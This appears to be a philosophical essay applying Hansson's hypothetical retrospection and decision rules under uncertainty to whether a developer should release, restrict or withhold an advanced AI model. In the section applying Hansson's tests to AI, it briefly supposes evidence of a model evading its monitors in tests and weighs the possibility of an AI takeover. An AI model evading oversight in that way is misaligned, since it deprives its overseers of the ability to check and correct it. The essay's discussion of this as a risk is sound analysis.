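# Hypothetical retrospection as a rule for deciding when to release advanced AI

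## Deciding under uncertainty whether to release an AI model

A company that has trained an advanced AI model must decide whether to offer it to everyone, offer it only to selected users or only under special safeguards, or hold it back. Hypothetical retrospection is a method for making choices whose outcomes depend heavily on events that nobody can foresee with confidence. The person deciding imagines looking back on the choice from various possible futures and asks, in each of them, whether she could defend it, given what she knew when she made it. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed the method in 2007 as a general aid to moral reasoning about risk, using examples such as fire alarms and seat belts.

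General release comes in two forms. Many developers run the model on their own computers and let the public use it through an app or a programming interface, so they can monitor its use, tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. Others publish the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, so that anyone can download a copy and run it privately. Restricted release also varies. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, records on its policy page a 2024 plan for tiered access, under which ordinary users get the standard safeguards, while partners who pass a check on their trustworthiness and their project's value can have the safeguards adjusted. A developer may also hold a model back, whether for two weeks or permanently. The model can still cause harm during that time, since staff may continue to train, test and use it inside the company.

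### Why the choice is hard

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities by giving it tasks. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a danger threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling out that threshold with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

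More testing cannot remove all uncertainty about whether a model is safe. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, quotes Luciano Floridi and colleagues as saying that nobody can be certain an AI application is safe without testing it in all possible contexts, which is impossible. Other dangerous industries rely on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are under control. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats them as a goal and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

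Some mistakes are also permanent. If a developer publishes a model's weights and then learns of a dangerous use, it cannot recall them. Other people already have copies and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it, though this only prevents future use.

Waiting has drawbacks, even if these considerations seem to favour it. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might reach its most serious level of cybersecurity danger. Partly for that reason, it paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the effect of the stricter security as "great cost and delays to frontier research". Those burdens fall on the company. Delay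 also harms other people if a treatment or a software repair that the model would have helped with arrives later, and a moral assessment has reason to consider harm to them separately from harm to the company. Nordström, writing about government policy on AI, doubts that delay always leads to a better decision, because further information can't resolve some of what decision-makers don't know.

The decision also depends on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the usual argument against pausing alone. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one pauses to build safeguards while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument suits a company that wants to continue anyway, and Anthropic writes that the situation has not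 yet arisen. The argument could still be right, but whether it is right at a given time depends on what competitors are about to do, which the developer mostly has to guess.

### Capability thresholds

Many developers try to settle part of the question in advance by writing down capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards or to withholding a model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in most of the company safety policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

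A developer using a threshold roughly does the following: it describes an ability that would be dangerous, tests its models for that ability, and requires certain safeguards if a model has it. One of Anthropic's thresholds describes a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Such a model must have filters that block dangerous exchanges, with exemptions only for trusted users, and security against theft of its weights. If the tests leave doubt, the developer may treat the model as having the dangerous ability, as OpenAI did when it applied its strictest security to Astra because the model might be that capable.

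Companies differ in how many capability levels they set. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two. A model that reaches "High" must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it is deployed, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

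They also differ in how firmly a threshold binds them. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations on its own. Frameworks of this type have also influenced legislation, including California's SB-53 and the European Union's AI Act. Setting a threshold allows some decisions to be made earlier, before a finished model and a launch schedule create pressure. Someone still has to choose where to set the threshold and what counts as evidence that a model has crossed it.

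### Risk, uncertainty and great uncertainty

In everyday speech, a risk is anything bad that might happen. In decision theory, the study of how to choose well given one's aims, a person decides under *risk* when she knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each, and under *uncertainty* when she does not know the probabilities or knows them too vaguely to rely on.

Pure cases of risk are rare. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, found clear ones only in textbook examples with dice and coins assumed to be fair. Treating any other decision as one under risk simplifies it. This can be a good simplification for a well-established component, because engineers know how often it fails. For a new type of component, they have only experts' estimates, which can be wrong.

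People also treat less as known when the stakes are higher. Hansson imagines checking a revolver carefully and saying that he knows it is unloaded. If somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse and go back to talking about probabilities. A developer's finding that its model cannot do some dangerous thing is provisional in the same way. It may be good enough for planning the next round of tests but not for publishing the weights.

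Bayesians, who hold that an ideally rational person attaches a probability to every claim about the world, would object that uncertainty in this sense can always be turned into risk. Hansson answers that people have nowhere near the mental capacity to maintain such a network of probabilities, so a theory meant for them has to allow cruder attitudes, such as "it is possible that this may happen". One can accept this and still think a rough number is better than none, but a rough number, once written down, looks just like a well-founded one.

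*Great uncertainty*, a term Hansson used in the title of a 1996 article, goes beyond both. Besides lacking probabilities, the decision-maker may not know all the options, what outcomes are possible, or where the problem begins and ends. Nordström argues that public policy on AI belongs in this category because nobody agrees on exactly what AI is, even the kinds of effects it will have are hard to foresee, and the technology moves faster than the institutions meant to govern it. She draws on a classification of Hansson's that separates, among other types, uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about what is possible. More research may resolve the first, but the second can remain however much research is done.

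Nordström writes about narrow AI in public services, which is quite different from releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), but much of her diagnosis still applies. A developer can estimate how often its model will answer familiar kinds of questions wrongly, but it cannot list every use that millions of people will find for the model. It is also not obvious whether the developer is deciding only about this model or also about the successors that the model will help build.

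### Three familiar decision rules

Decision theorists describe a choice by listing the *alternatives*, which are the decision-maker's options, and the *outcomes* each could lead to. Suppose someone planning a party can hold it on the lawn, under an awning or in a hall. There is a 20 per cent chance of rain, and she scores each outcome out of ten.

| Alternative | Dry (80%) | Rain (20%) | Expected value | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
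|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Awning | 7 | 4 | 6.4 | 4 | 3 |
| Hall | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The *expected value* of an alternative is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The rule is to choose the alternative with the highest expected value. The lawn's expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so she should hold the party there.

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the alternative whose worst outcome is least bad. That is the hall, which never scores below 5.

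*Minimax regret* defines regret as the shortfall between what an alternative delivers and the best she could have had in the same weather. The rule is to choose the alternative whose largest regret is smallest. This time that is the awning, which falls 3 points short of the lawn if the day is dry and 1 point short of the hall if it rains.

The three rules give different answers, and only the first uses the 20 per cent. If the chance of rain were 90 per cent, the other two would still recommend the same thing, which is sensible if the forecast is worthless but not if it is good. Hansson's *Risk* (2007), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a well-known dispute in political philosophy that also depends on whether the choosers can use probabilities. John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic arrangements of their society without knowing how likely they were to end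 up in any particular position in it, and concluded that they would choose by maximin. John Harsanyi allowed them to know the probabilities and had them maximise expected value.

### Hansson's complaint and his proposal

Hansson objects that all three rules take the values of the outcomes as given and then handle the lack of knowledge by calculation. Moral philosophers have mostly accepted this division of labour. Hansson writes that "ethics still lives in a Newtonian world", because they discuss actions whose results everyone knows beforehand and leave decision theorists to add the probabilities afterwards.

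Hansson thinks the division loses something. In one of his examples, throwing a brick from a tall building at a person is a different wrong from throwing one without first checking whether anybody is below, and the difference isn't simply one of probability. It matters who takes a risk, who has to bear it, whether they agreed to it and what they get in return. A defender of the standard approach can try to include all of this in the outcomes, so that "ten people die" and "ten people die from a risk they never accepted" get different scores. Hansson allows that outcomes can be defined that broadly, but replies that this would still miss the moral character of taking the risk, which belongs to the act and is there even when nothing goes wrong. His reply has some force in the case of AI, where a few people decide on a release and most of those exposed to its consequences have not been asked.

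Hansson's 2007 paper, "Hypothetical Retrospection", offers a way to reason directly about such acts. For each alternative, the decision-maker imagines courses of events that could follow, especially those in which the choice would be hardest to defend. She then imagines herself at a later moment in one of them and judges the choice by the moral values she holds now and by what she had good reason to believe when she chose. She should pick an alternative that is morally acceptable from every such viewpoint or, if there is none, one that comes as close to that as possible. Hansson was motivated partly by the observation that people who have chosen by expected value rarely defend the choice in those terms after a serious accident. He presented the procedure as a framework for moral argument, to be filled in with moral judgements from elsewhere. His 2013 book, *The Ethics of Risk*, also develops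 the idea that exposing a person to a risk can be acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

Nobody appears to have published an application of hypothetical retrospection to the release of a frontier AI model. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker and colleagues turned the procedure into software that a machine can use to weigh its own choices, but they did not address a company's decision to release a model. Nordström's work is closer to the subject but uses other tools, chiefly attention to how policy-makers frame a problem and when they decide it. Anyone who uses the method to judge a particular release therefore has no earlier such applications to check the result against.

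## The procedure and its decision rule

People often try to talk one another out of a plan by saying, "Don't do that, you'll regret it." Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, calls this the foresight argument. It works best when the consequences are fairly certain. For example, someone about to drink too much knows roughly how she will feel the next morning, and thinking about it may be enough to stop her.

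A choice with uncertain consequences can lead to many possible courses of events, and Hansson calls each one a *branch*. He follows a branch up to a particular moment, and the two together make up a *viewpoint* from which someone could look back on the choice. Any branch can supply an argument about what to do today. Hansson's aim is that the person who chose should not have to conclude that she acted wrongly, whichever branch comes about.

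Hansson acknowledges that the idea has precedents. Plato's Socrates recommended careful thought about one's future interests, and John Rawls wrote that a rational person acts so that he "need never blame himself no matter how things finally transpire". According to Hansson, several writers came close to his procedure but stopped short of it because they found a strategy of avoiding regret implausible, and he agrees that such a strategy is implausible.

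### Why predicted regret is a poor guide

Hansson's example is an investor who declines to put her savings into a high-risk company. Six months later, the company has boomed. She may regret staying out and still think, correctly, that she did the right thing given what she knew. Her regret comes from information she didn't have when she chose. A developer is in much the same position if it holds a model back because it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, then sees a rival release a similar model without incident.

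Hansson borrows a distinction from the philosopher Michael Weber between *outcome regret*, which concerns how things turned out, and *decision-making regret*, in which the person can see, looking back, that she already had a reason to choose differently. Only decision-making regret matters in hypothetical retrospection. The investor has only outcome regret, but she might have decision-making regret as well if a reliable report on the company had been lying unread on her desk. In *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, part of their work on consumers, Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007) similarly distinguish regret about the process of deciding from regret about the result.

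The regret in minimax regret is closer to outcome regret, since rain on the lawn party counts the same whatever the forecast was.

A person can also reasonably do something she knows she will regret. Lloyd Humberstone argued this in 1980 with a betting example, which Restall (2006) retells in *On the Cable Guy Paradox*. A man bets some money on a horse in the Melbourne Cup. He will regret having bet if the horse loses, and regret not having bet more if it wins. The only stakes he is not certain to regret are nothing and everything he has, so a policy of avoiding certain regret would forbid every modest bet.

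Restall was not sure the example is completely convincing. One could object that the winner has nothing to reproach himself for, since he had no reason beforehand to bet more, but this objection relies on separating regret about the outcome from regret about the decision, as Hansson recommends. Paul Weirich defended Humberstone's conclusion with a different argument in 1981, and Hansson finds both arguments convincing.

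Zeelenberg and Pieters report that, in a 1992 study by Simonson, consumers who had to consider their possible regret before choosing became more inclined towards conventional options, such as well-known brands. Two investment researchers had explained such behaviour by suggesting that people blame themselves if they buy shares in an unusual company and the shares fall, whereas a fall in IBM's shares feels like an act of God. This makes the conventional choice easier to live with, but not better. A developer could get the same comfort from releasing whatever its competitors have already released. Hypothetical retrospection would go wrong in a similar way if "defensible" came to mean "unlikely to attract blame", so it is important that Hansson uses it to mean "morally acceptable".

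Bernard Williams attacked Rawls's principle on other grounds. In "Moral Luck", which the website Information Philosopher reproduces, he points out that a person's choices help to form the self who will later judge them. At fifty, someone who went into banking at twenty will probably judge that decision as a banker would, so if she has no regrets, this may only show that the choice changed how she judges. Williams adds that if people answer to their future selves as a trustee answers to the people whose money she manages, they would have to live cautiously, because a trustee may not gamble with that money even when those people would get all the winnings. But Rawls seems to have meant his principle to leave open how much risk to take.

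Predicted regret still has some value. Schroeder (2018), in *Why You'll Regret Not Reading This Paper*, defends a role for it in major life decisions, on the grounds that narrative is important to how people understand themselves. Hansson, however, is mainly concerned with decisions that affect others, where the story the decision-maker can later tell about her own life seems less important.

### What the person looking back may take into account

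Hansson's remedy is to specify how the imagined person in the future should judge the decision. One requirement is that she reason "given what I then knew", leaving aside what she has learned since. The decision-maker imagines a future in order to take it seriously as a possibility. If she also pretended to know that it would happen, she would be solving an easier problem than the one she has.

Hansson summarises the procedure in terms of what the decision-maker was *justified in believing* at the time, which is a stricter standard than what she actually believed. Suppose a developer's managers think a model is harmless because nobody has tested it for dangerous abilities. They can truthfully say later that they knew of no danger. But they were not justified in believing there was none, and they knew the model hadn't been tested.

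McQueen (2017), in *When should we regret?*, defends a similar standard for regrets people already have. In one example, Sam, who loves trying new food, orders an exotic dish and gets sick. A biochemist who had studied her body might have predicted this, but Sam had no practical access to that information, so she should shrug off her regret. In another, David, who knows that drink makes him tiresome, orders a strong cocktail on a first date. He had all the information he needed, so he should accept his regret and learn from it.

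McQueen wants to spare people needless pain, so McQueen's test is mild. A decision passes if it made sense given the person's own values and projects at the time, so a callous decision by a callous person could pass. Hansson asks whether the decision was morally acceptable, which is a harder test to pass.

Williams would reject the condition about information for some decisions. He imagines a painter he calls Gauguin, who turns away from people with pressing claims on him in order to paint, though he cannot know whether he has the gift. Williams argues that only success could justify this choice, and the painter cannot cite success when he makes it. If Williams is right, what someone knew at the time does not always settle whether he was justified.

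Williams gives little support to a laboratory that would use this argument to defend exposing the public to danger because it was convinced that its model would cure diseases. Even if the painter succeeds, Williams says, the people who suffered from his choice do not have to accept his justification. Williams also rejects a moral rule that would excuse anyone convinced of his own greatness, because it would allow obstinacy and self-delusion to serve as justifications. Hansson's condition therefore holds up fairly well for choices that put other people at risk.

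The person looking back also applies the moral values she holds while deliberating, even if she expects them to change. Hansson argues that only these values bind her then, and that she has no reason to follow values she expects to acquire but does not endorse.

Hansson's condition answers part of Williams's worry about choices that shape the person who later judges them. Suppose a company's executives expect to care less about their users' privacy after several profitable years. If they went by predicted regret, this expected change would count in favour of a careless release, since they would not mind it later, but Hansson's condition gives it no weight.

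Williams had anticipated this kind of reply. He wrote that someone who judges a future life by what they want today has a fixed standard, but not necessarily a relevant one. This is a good point about careers and marriages, where a person will have to live with wants she doesn't yet have. Hansson largely accepts it for personal preferences, saying that it is often reasonable to take expected changes in them into account. He limits his condition to moral values, though he admits that the boundary between the two is not always clear.

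A harder case is someone who expects to change her moral views for good reasons. If she thinks further reflection would show her present view is mistaken, she seems to have some reason to doubt it already. Perhaps the best reply is that she also cares now about getting morality right, so by her present values she should think for longer if she has time.

In some futures the decision-maker cannot look back, for instance because she has died. Hansson then allows an imagined evaluator with the same moral standards to take her place. This matters for decisions about AI because nobody survives in some of the futures that people fear most.

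Hansson's last condition is that the judgement should cover the whole course of events from the decision onwards, including how the final situation came about. Suppose two developers' models both have a flaw that lets fraudsters empty some users' accounts. One developer warns its users at once, while the other hides the flaw for months, until the banks have refunded everyone. A year later no user has lost money in either case, so someone who looked only at the final situation would see little difference between them.

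### Citing the futures that did not happen

The decision-maker may also defend her choice by pointing to branches other than the one she is looking back from. Hansson gives the example of a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a building he will use only temporarily. When he gives up the building, the alarm has never gone off. He can still defend the decision because a fire was possible when he made it, and in that branch the alarm would have saved lives. If he considered only what happened, he would have to call the money wasted.

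Now suppose there is a fire. The owner regrets not buying a sprinkler system, which would have been highly effective but much more expensive than the alarm. He may still think he decided correctly, because a future without a fire was much more likely, and in that future the cost of the sprinklers would have made other investments impossible.

Without this, Hansson's demand for acceptability in every branch would be unrealistic, because the owner would need a choice that looked ideal both after a fire and after years without one. Instead, he needs a choice that was a reasonable way to prepare for both possibilities.

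Citing the other branches may not be enough to justify his decision. His defence of not buying sprinklers works only if a fire really was improbable and the sprinklers really were that expensive. It may also depend on what he bought instead. Injured workers might accept his decision if he spent the money on safer machinery, but would be unlikely to accept it if he spent the money on a grander lobby. His critics can cite other branches too. If he had installed no protection at all and no fire had broken out, a safety inspector could still tell him that he had wronged his staff, because a fire might have broken out.

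Hansson's rule is about which alternative to choose, and a choice that satisfies it can still leave duties to the people it harms. Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something no bystander feels, and people would have doubts about him if he got over it too easily. He may want to do something for the child's family. Likewise, a developer whose release was defensible but led to harm might owe the victims help or compensation.

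### Choosing an alternative

The rule itself is short: choose an alternative that is morally acceptable from every viewpoint at which one has chosen it.

If several alternatives are acceptable from every viewpoint, the decision-maker may choose any of them, even if some are morally better than others. This makes the rule more permissive than maximising expected value, which requires choosing an alternative with the highest score.

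Sometimes no alternative is acceptable in every branch. Hansson expects this especially where the stakes are high and people's interests conflict. After a serious accident that everyone had thought very improbable, people almost always learn something that makes them see their earlier conduct differently. The accident also gives them a reason to ask whether they were justified in thinking it so improbable. They can rarely say that they did enough. Yet the precautions that would have let them say so might be too burdensome to defend in the likelier branches, where no accident happens.

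Hansson treats these cases as a kind of *moral dilemma*. The term usually refers to a situation in which none of a person's alternatives is morally acceptable, but Hansson widens it to include situations in which no alternative is acceptable in every branch. A person in such a dilemma cannot escape it without fault, but some responses are better than others. Hansson advises choosing an alternative that is not morally inferior to any other, and there may be more than one.

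He makes this precise in a footnote, which he admits is "somewhat overexact". *A* is the set of alternatives and *V* is the set of viewpoints. For an alternative *a* and a viewpoint *v*, *f*(*a*,*v*) is the degree to which *a* violates moral requirements as seen from *v*. If it is zero, there is no violation, and a higher number means a worse one. The decision-maker faces a dilemma if and only if

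for every *a* in *A* there is some *v* in *V* such that *f*(*a*,*v*) > 0.

In that case she should choose an *a* such that, for every *a*′ in *A*,

max over *v* of *f*(*a*′,*v*) ≥ max over *v* of *f*(*a*,*v*).

Here *a*′ stands for any alternative she compares with *a*, and "max over *v*" means the highest degree of violation she finds from any viewpoint. She therefore picks an alternative whose worst violation is smallest. The inequality also covers the case where an alternative is acceptable from every viewpoint, because its maximum is then zero, the lowest possible value. The footnote uses a single set *V* for all the alternatives. In the main text, however, Hansson judges an alternative only from viewpoints at which the person has chosen it, so the maximum for *a* should be taken over the viewpoints that follow *a*.

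Suppose the factory owner arrives at the following degrees of violation. The numbers are invented.

| Alternative | No fire | Fire | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Alarm only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Alarm and sprinklers | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Leaving the building unprotected is a serious violation even if there is no fire, because the owner has still exposed his workers to the danger. The sprinklers score 3 without a fire because paying for them meant dismissing staff. The alarm scores 2 after a fire because a worker with poor hearing missed it, which the owner had not thought about. One may doubt whether the two columns should differ, since he knows the same things in both when he chooses. In Hansson's own version, the alarm would score zero in both columns, and the owner could simply choose it. Here every row has a number above zero, so he faces a dilemma. He should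 still buy only the alarm, because its worst score, 2, is lower than the worst score of any other option.

Only the order of the numbers matters. If the owner replaced 2, 3, 5 and 8 with 1, 10, 11 and 500, he would make the same choice. He has to decide which violations are worse than others but not by how much, whereas an expected value depends on the size of the gaps between the numbers. Ranking the violations can still be difficult, because he has to compare a danger to one worker in one future with the loss of several people's jobs in another, and the formula doesn't include a method for doing that.

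The formula also compares alternatives only by their worst violations. Suppose one alternative has a violation of 2 from one viewpoint and none from the others, while a second has a violation of 2 from all of them. Their worst violations are equal, so the decision-maker may choose either, although the first looks clearly better. She could break such ties by comparing the next-worst violations, but Hansson does not include this step.

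### Where the probabilities are

Like maximin, the rule compares alternatives only by their worst results, and its formula contains no probabilities. But maximin uses the values of outcomes, whereas *f*(*a*,*v*) represents a moral judgement. Hansson points out that whoever makes that judgement should already have considered the probabilities known at the time of the decision.

Suppose the host of the party imagines herself on the lawn in the rain, explaining her choice to wet guests. She has a good excuse if the forecast gave a 2 per cent chance of rain, so the degree of violation is low or zero, but she has no excuse if it gave 90 per cent. The factory owner's judgements would change in the same way if he learned that fires were common in buildings like his. He would find it harder to defend having bought only an alarm after a fire, and easier to defend having paid for the sprinklers after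 years without one. The numbers in the table would change, and he might choose differently.

Hansson gives no equation for turning a probability into a degree of violation. The decision-maker can therefore use vague information, such as that one event is much likelier than another, without inventing a figure for it. But this freedom also lets her reach the answer she wants by making judgments that favor it at this step.

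### A framework for moral argument

Hansson explains why his framework for argument is not a complete moral theory by comparing it with Rawls's theory, which has two main parts. The first is a framework for reasoning called the *original position*, an imagined choice of a society by people who do not know their place in it. The second is a set of criteria for judging actions and institutions, chiefly Rawls's two principles of justice. Rawls noted that a person could accept either part without the other.

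Hansson compares hypothetical retrospection to the original position, and maximising expected value to the principles of justice. If he is right, someone could in principle maximise expected value within hypothetical retrospection. She could define *f*(*a*,*v*) as the amount by which the expected value of *a* falls short of the highest expected value available. Then *f* would be the same from every viewpoint, and the formula would lead her to the alternative with the highest expected value. Hansson would object that her moral view ignores who bears the risks and who gets the benefits, but she would still be following the formula.

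Hypothetical retrospection differs from Rawls's framework in two ways. First, it uses only situations that could really come about, whereas nobody will ever be in the original position. Second, Hansson wants people to apply his framework directly to the problem in front of them, while Rawls's produces principles that people then apply to particular problems. A developer following Hansson would therefore examine each release on its own merits. If it wanted a general rule, such as a capability threshold, it would have to treat adopting that rule as another decision that it might one day need to defend.

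People who use the framework supply its moral content, so two of them can follow it correctly and still disagree. One may think it wrong to expose anybody to a serious risk without consent, while the other thinks that large enough benefits to the public can make up for it. Hansson hoped that looking back would still bring people closer to agreement. In his experience of risk management, people who argue after an accident mostly agree about what should have been done and disagree about who should have done it. He had no data on whether imagined accidents have the same effect and left the question open.

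## Choosing the futures from which to look back

Any choice can lead to far more futures than a person could examine. Hansson therefore proposes examining, for each option, the future in which it would be hardest to defend. If the decision-maker can defend the option in that future, she can defend it in the easier ones too. Hansson calls this approach refutationist because she tries to defeat each option, much as a scientist might test a hypothesis by looking for the result most likely to disprove it.

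The branch in which a decision is hardest to defend is not always the one with the worst outcome. Suppose a developer releases a model and criminals use it to empty some bank accounts, by a method that a tester had reported but nobody had followed up. In another branch, the criminals steal ten times as much by a method nobody had reason to suspect. The developer would find the release harder to defend after the first theft, even though the second does more damage.

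The developer must also search the branches that follow from holding the model back. In one, attackers shut down a hospital through a software flaw that the model would have found. After a restricted release, the hospital might not be among the selected users. People can easily search unevenly. A safety team might find many disasters after a release and few after a delay, while a sales team might do the reverse. One remedy, which Hansson does not mention, would be to have an option's opponents look for the branches that count against it.

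### How far ahead to look

Hansson thinks the search will seldom run far into the future. The further ahead the decision-maker looks, the less she knows about what difference her choice between two alternatives made. The branches that follow from them generally differ less in value that far ahead, so she is unlikely to find the strongest objection to either alternative there.

If a decision-maker imagines that a trivial choice leads to a war a century later, the war gives her no reason to prefer either option, because she can imagine the same after the opposite choice. This is a reply to the objection that individual branches can differ without limit.

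A developer that publishes a model's weights can never recall them, but publishing them may make less difference within a year or two if others publish equally capable models. But if a release leads to an attack that kills a million people, the branch without the attack remains better however far ahead the developer looks. The developer would not need to look that far to see this, because a week after the attack it would already know that the loss was permanent.

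Slow effects cause more trouble for Hansson's argument. Suppose companies stop training junior staff because a model does their work, and twenty years later they run short of experienced people. A developer that looked only two years ahead would miss this. It should look further if it has a specific reason to connect the shortage with this release, but often it will have reason to connect the shortage only with AI in general. Hansson claims only that the search stays short "in typical cases", which allows for exceptions like this.

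### Comparing options at equal levels of knowledge

Hansson also wants the decision-maker to describe the branches of different alternatives in the same respects, if possible. In his example, she can have 10,000 euros a month from now or a lottery ticket with a 50 per cent chance of winning 30,000 euros a year from now. If she looks back after a month, she knows how taking the money turned out but not how the ticket did. She should look back after a year, when she would know both. Hansson compares describing the alternatives in different respects to judging two opera performances from a sound recording of one and a silent film of the other.

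After one month, the ticket has not yet lost in any branch, so she would miss the point at which choosing it is hardest to defend. Looking back after twelve months lets her consider the branches in which it has lost, though she still has to judge her choice by what she knew when she made it.

A developer could make the same mistake by looking back from only a month after a release. By then users already like the model, but someone who wants to plan an attack with it may need a year. The developer should choose a date late enough for the attack to have succeeded or failed. It should use the same date for the branches in which it withheld the model.

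Waiting removes only part of the difference, however. A year after releasing a model, the developer has complaints and incident reports, but if it had withheld the model, nobody would know what users would have done with it. The developer can fill this gap by imagining the missing fact. For example, it can suppose that a particular group wants to attack a water company in the eighth month, then imagine what the group would do with the model and without it.

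### Futures that are merely possible

Many arguments about new technology rely on what could happen, without any estimate of how likely it is. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) studied such arguments in the debate on nanotechnology. He defines a *mere possibility argument* as one that draws a conclusion only from the possibility that an action will have certain consequences. In the negative version, *A* can lead to *B* and *B* would be bad, so nobody should do *A*. In the positive version, *B* would be good, so somebody should do *A*.

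Some of these arguments are convincing. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it could be loaded. He has no reason to believe that it is, but he should still take the warning seriously. The same form of argument is much weaker against research on tiny devices that carry drugs to an organ. The devices might prove toxic after years of use, but they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments.

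People can produce mere possibility arguments without limit. Almost any action could start a conflict that ends in war, and so could refraining from it. Hansson warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody has already raised, and against selecting those that support what one already believed. He proposes two tests in which the decision-maker looks for a rival possibility.

In the *test of alternative effects*, she looks for an opposite effect of the same action. An argument against *A* fails if *A* could also lead to a good result, *B*′, that is no less plausible than the bad result, *B*, and at least as urgent to bring about as *B* is to prevent. *B*′ also meets the plausibility condition if nobody can tell which result is more plausible. If the two are equally urgent, they cancel out, and if *B*′ is more urgent, the argument now favours *A*. For example, an opponent of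 nanotechnology may point out that armies could attack with insect-sized flying robots. A supporter can reply that governments could also use the robots to gather intelligence, and might be less likely to go to war if they knew more about each other. Hansson does not try to settle this dispute. He values the test because it makes both sides examine their assumptions.

In the *test of alternative causes*, she checks whether *B*, or something equally bad, is just as plausible without *A*. Hansson applies this test to the fear of a "nano divide" between people who have access to nanotechnology and people who do not. Any useful technology could create such a divide, including those that would be funded instead of nanotechnology. He also applies the test to the hope that nanotechnology will provide cheap desalination. Another technology might provide it instead, so until someone outlines how nanotechnology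 would do it, the hope is a reason to support research in general.

### Applying the tests to AI

A developer can use Hansson's tests to judge the claim that it should not release its new model because AI could take over the world. The tests are a better guide than whether the warning sounds like science fiction, which is a poor guide to whether it is right. In 2021 Nordström thought such warnings seemed like science fiction, and speculated that this was why governments had regulated AI less cautiously than genetically modified crops.

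A supporter of the release would first look for an opposite effect that matters as much. Faster drug discovery would probably not be enough, because preventing a permanent loss of human control is more urgent. She might suggest instead that the model could help people detect and stop a dangerous AI built by someone else. If nobody can tell which is more plausible, the takeover claim fails as a mere possibility argument. Its proponent could then offer more specific evidence, such as tests in which this model evaded its monitors. The supporter could no longer cancel the claim with a mere possibility.

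She could also point to an alternative cause, since a rival's model might take over even if this developer withholds its own. If withholding makes no difference, the danger gives this developer no reason to act alone, though it may be an excellent reason for all developers to stop together. But every developer can reason this way, and then they all release. The test allows the excuse whenever nobody can tell whether holding back would help. A developer that uses it should at least have tried to find out what its rivals plan and whether its own release would make them hurry.

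Promises about AI have to pass the same tests. Nordström discusses a claim from the recommendations of an expert group set up by the European Commission, that AI will make governments more efficient. An opposite effect is easy to find, because a system can base its decisions on unintended patterns. Nordström mentions a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned because the company could not stop it from favouring men. If treating citizens fairly is at least as urgent as saving time, the promise fails the first test. It may also fail the second, since a government could save time with simpler rules or ordinary software. A supporter would have to describe a particular task and explain why AI would do it better.

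The two claims still deserve different amounts of attention. Hansson suggests recognising serious cases of uncertainty by whether the possible effect is new, whether it has limits in space and time, and whether it would disturb a complex system that is in balance. An AI takeover would be new and have no obvious limits, while a somewhat slower tax office would be familiar and limited. This is a reason to investigate the takeover further before setting it aside, though it does not make a takeover likely.

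Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls arguments from rival possibilities "weak and preliminary" because more elaborate reasoning will replace them, though he thinks they may be useful as steps towards stronger arguments. That seems about right for AI, where developers can often replace a bare possibility with a test result. Hansson's *Coping with the Unpredictable Effects of Future Technologies* (2011) gives the two tests of such arguments a similarly limited role, as the third of five steps. People first look for possibilities that point in different directions, then use science to refute some or make them more specific. After the two tests, they judge how serious the remaining arguments are, and finally use hypothetical retrospection to look for a course of action they could defend.

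Some writers would prefer to drop remote possibilities at the start. Hopster, writing about how moral values may change, argues that possibilities with no serious chance of happening distract people who study the future. He wants a plausibility requirement but notes that few have considered what it should be. The pistol example shows why defining one is difficult, since the visitor should heed a warning that he has no reason to think true. A sensible requirement would probably be stricter when an action has real benefits than when somebody is doing it for fun.

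The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* describes a related complaint, that people who study the ethics of future AI concentrate on the worst outcomes and neglect the harm AI already does. Critics said the same in the debate on nanotechnology. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* similarly argues that speculation about the brain draws attention away from patient care. Hansson's search rule offers some protection against this neglect, because a familiar harm is often harder to defend than a speculative one. For example, a developer that knew its model gave some users dangerous medical advice would struggle to defend releasing it.

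### Deciding on AI policy under great uncertainty

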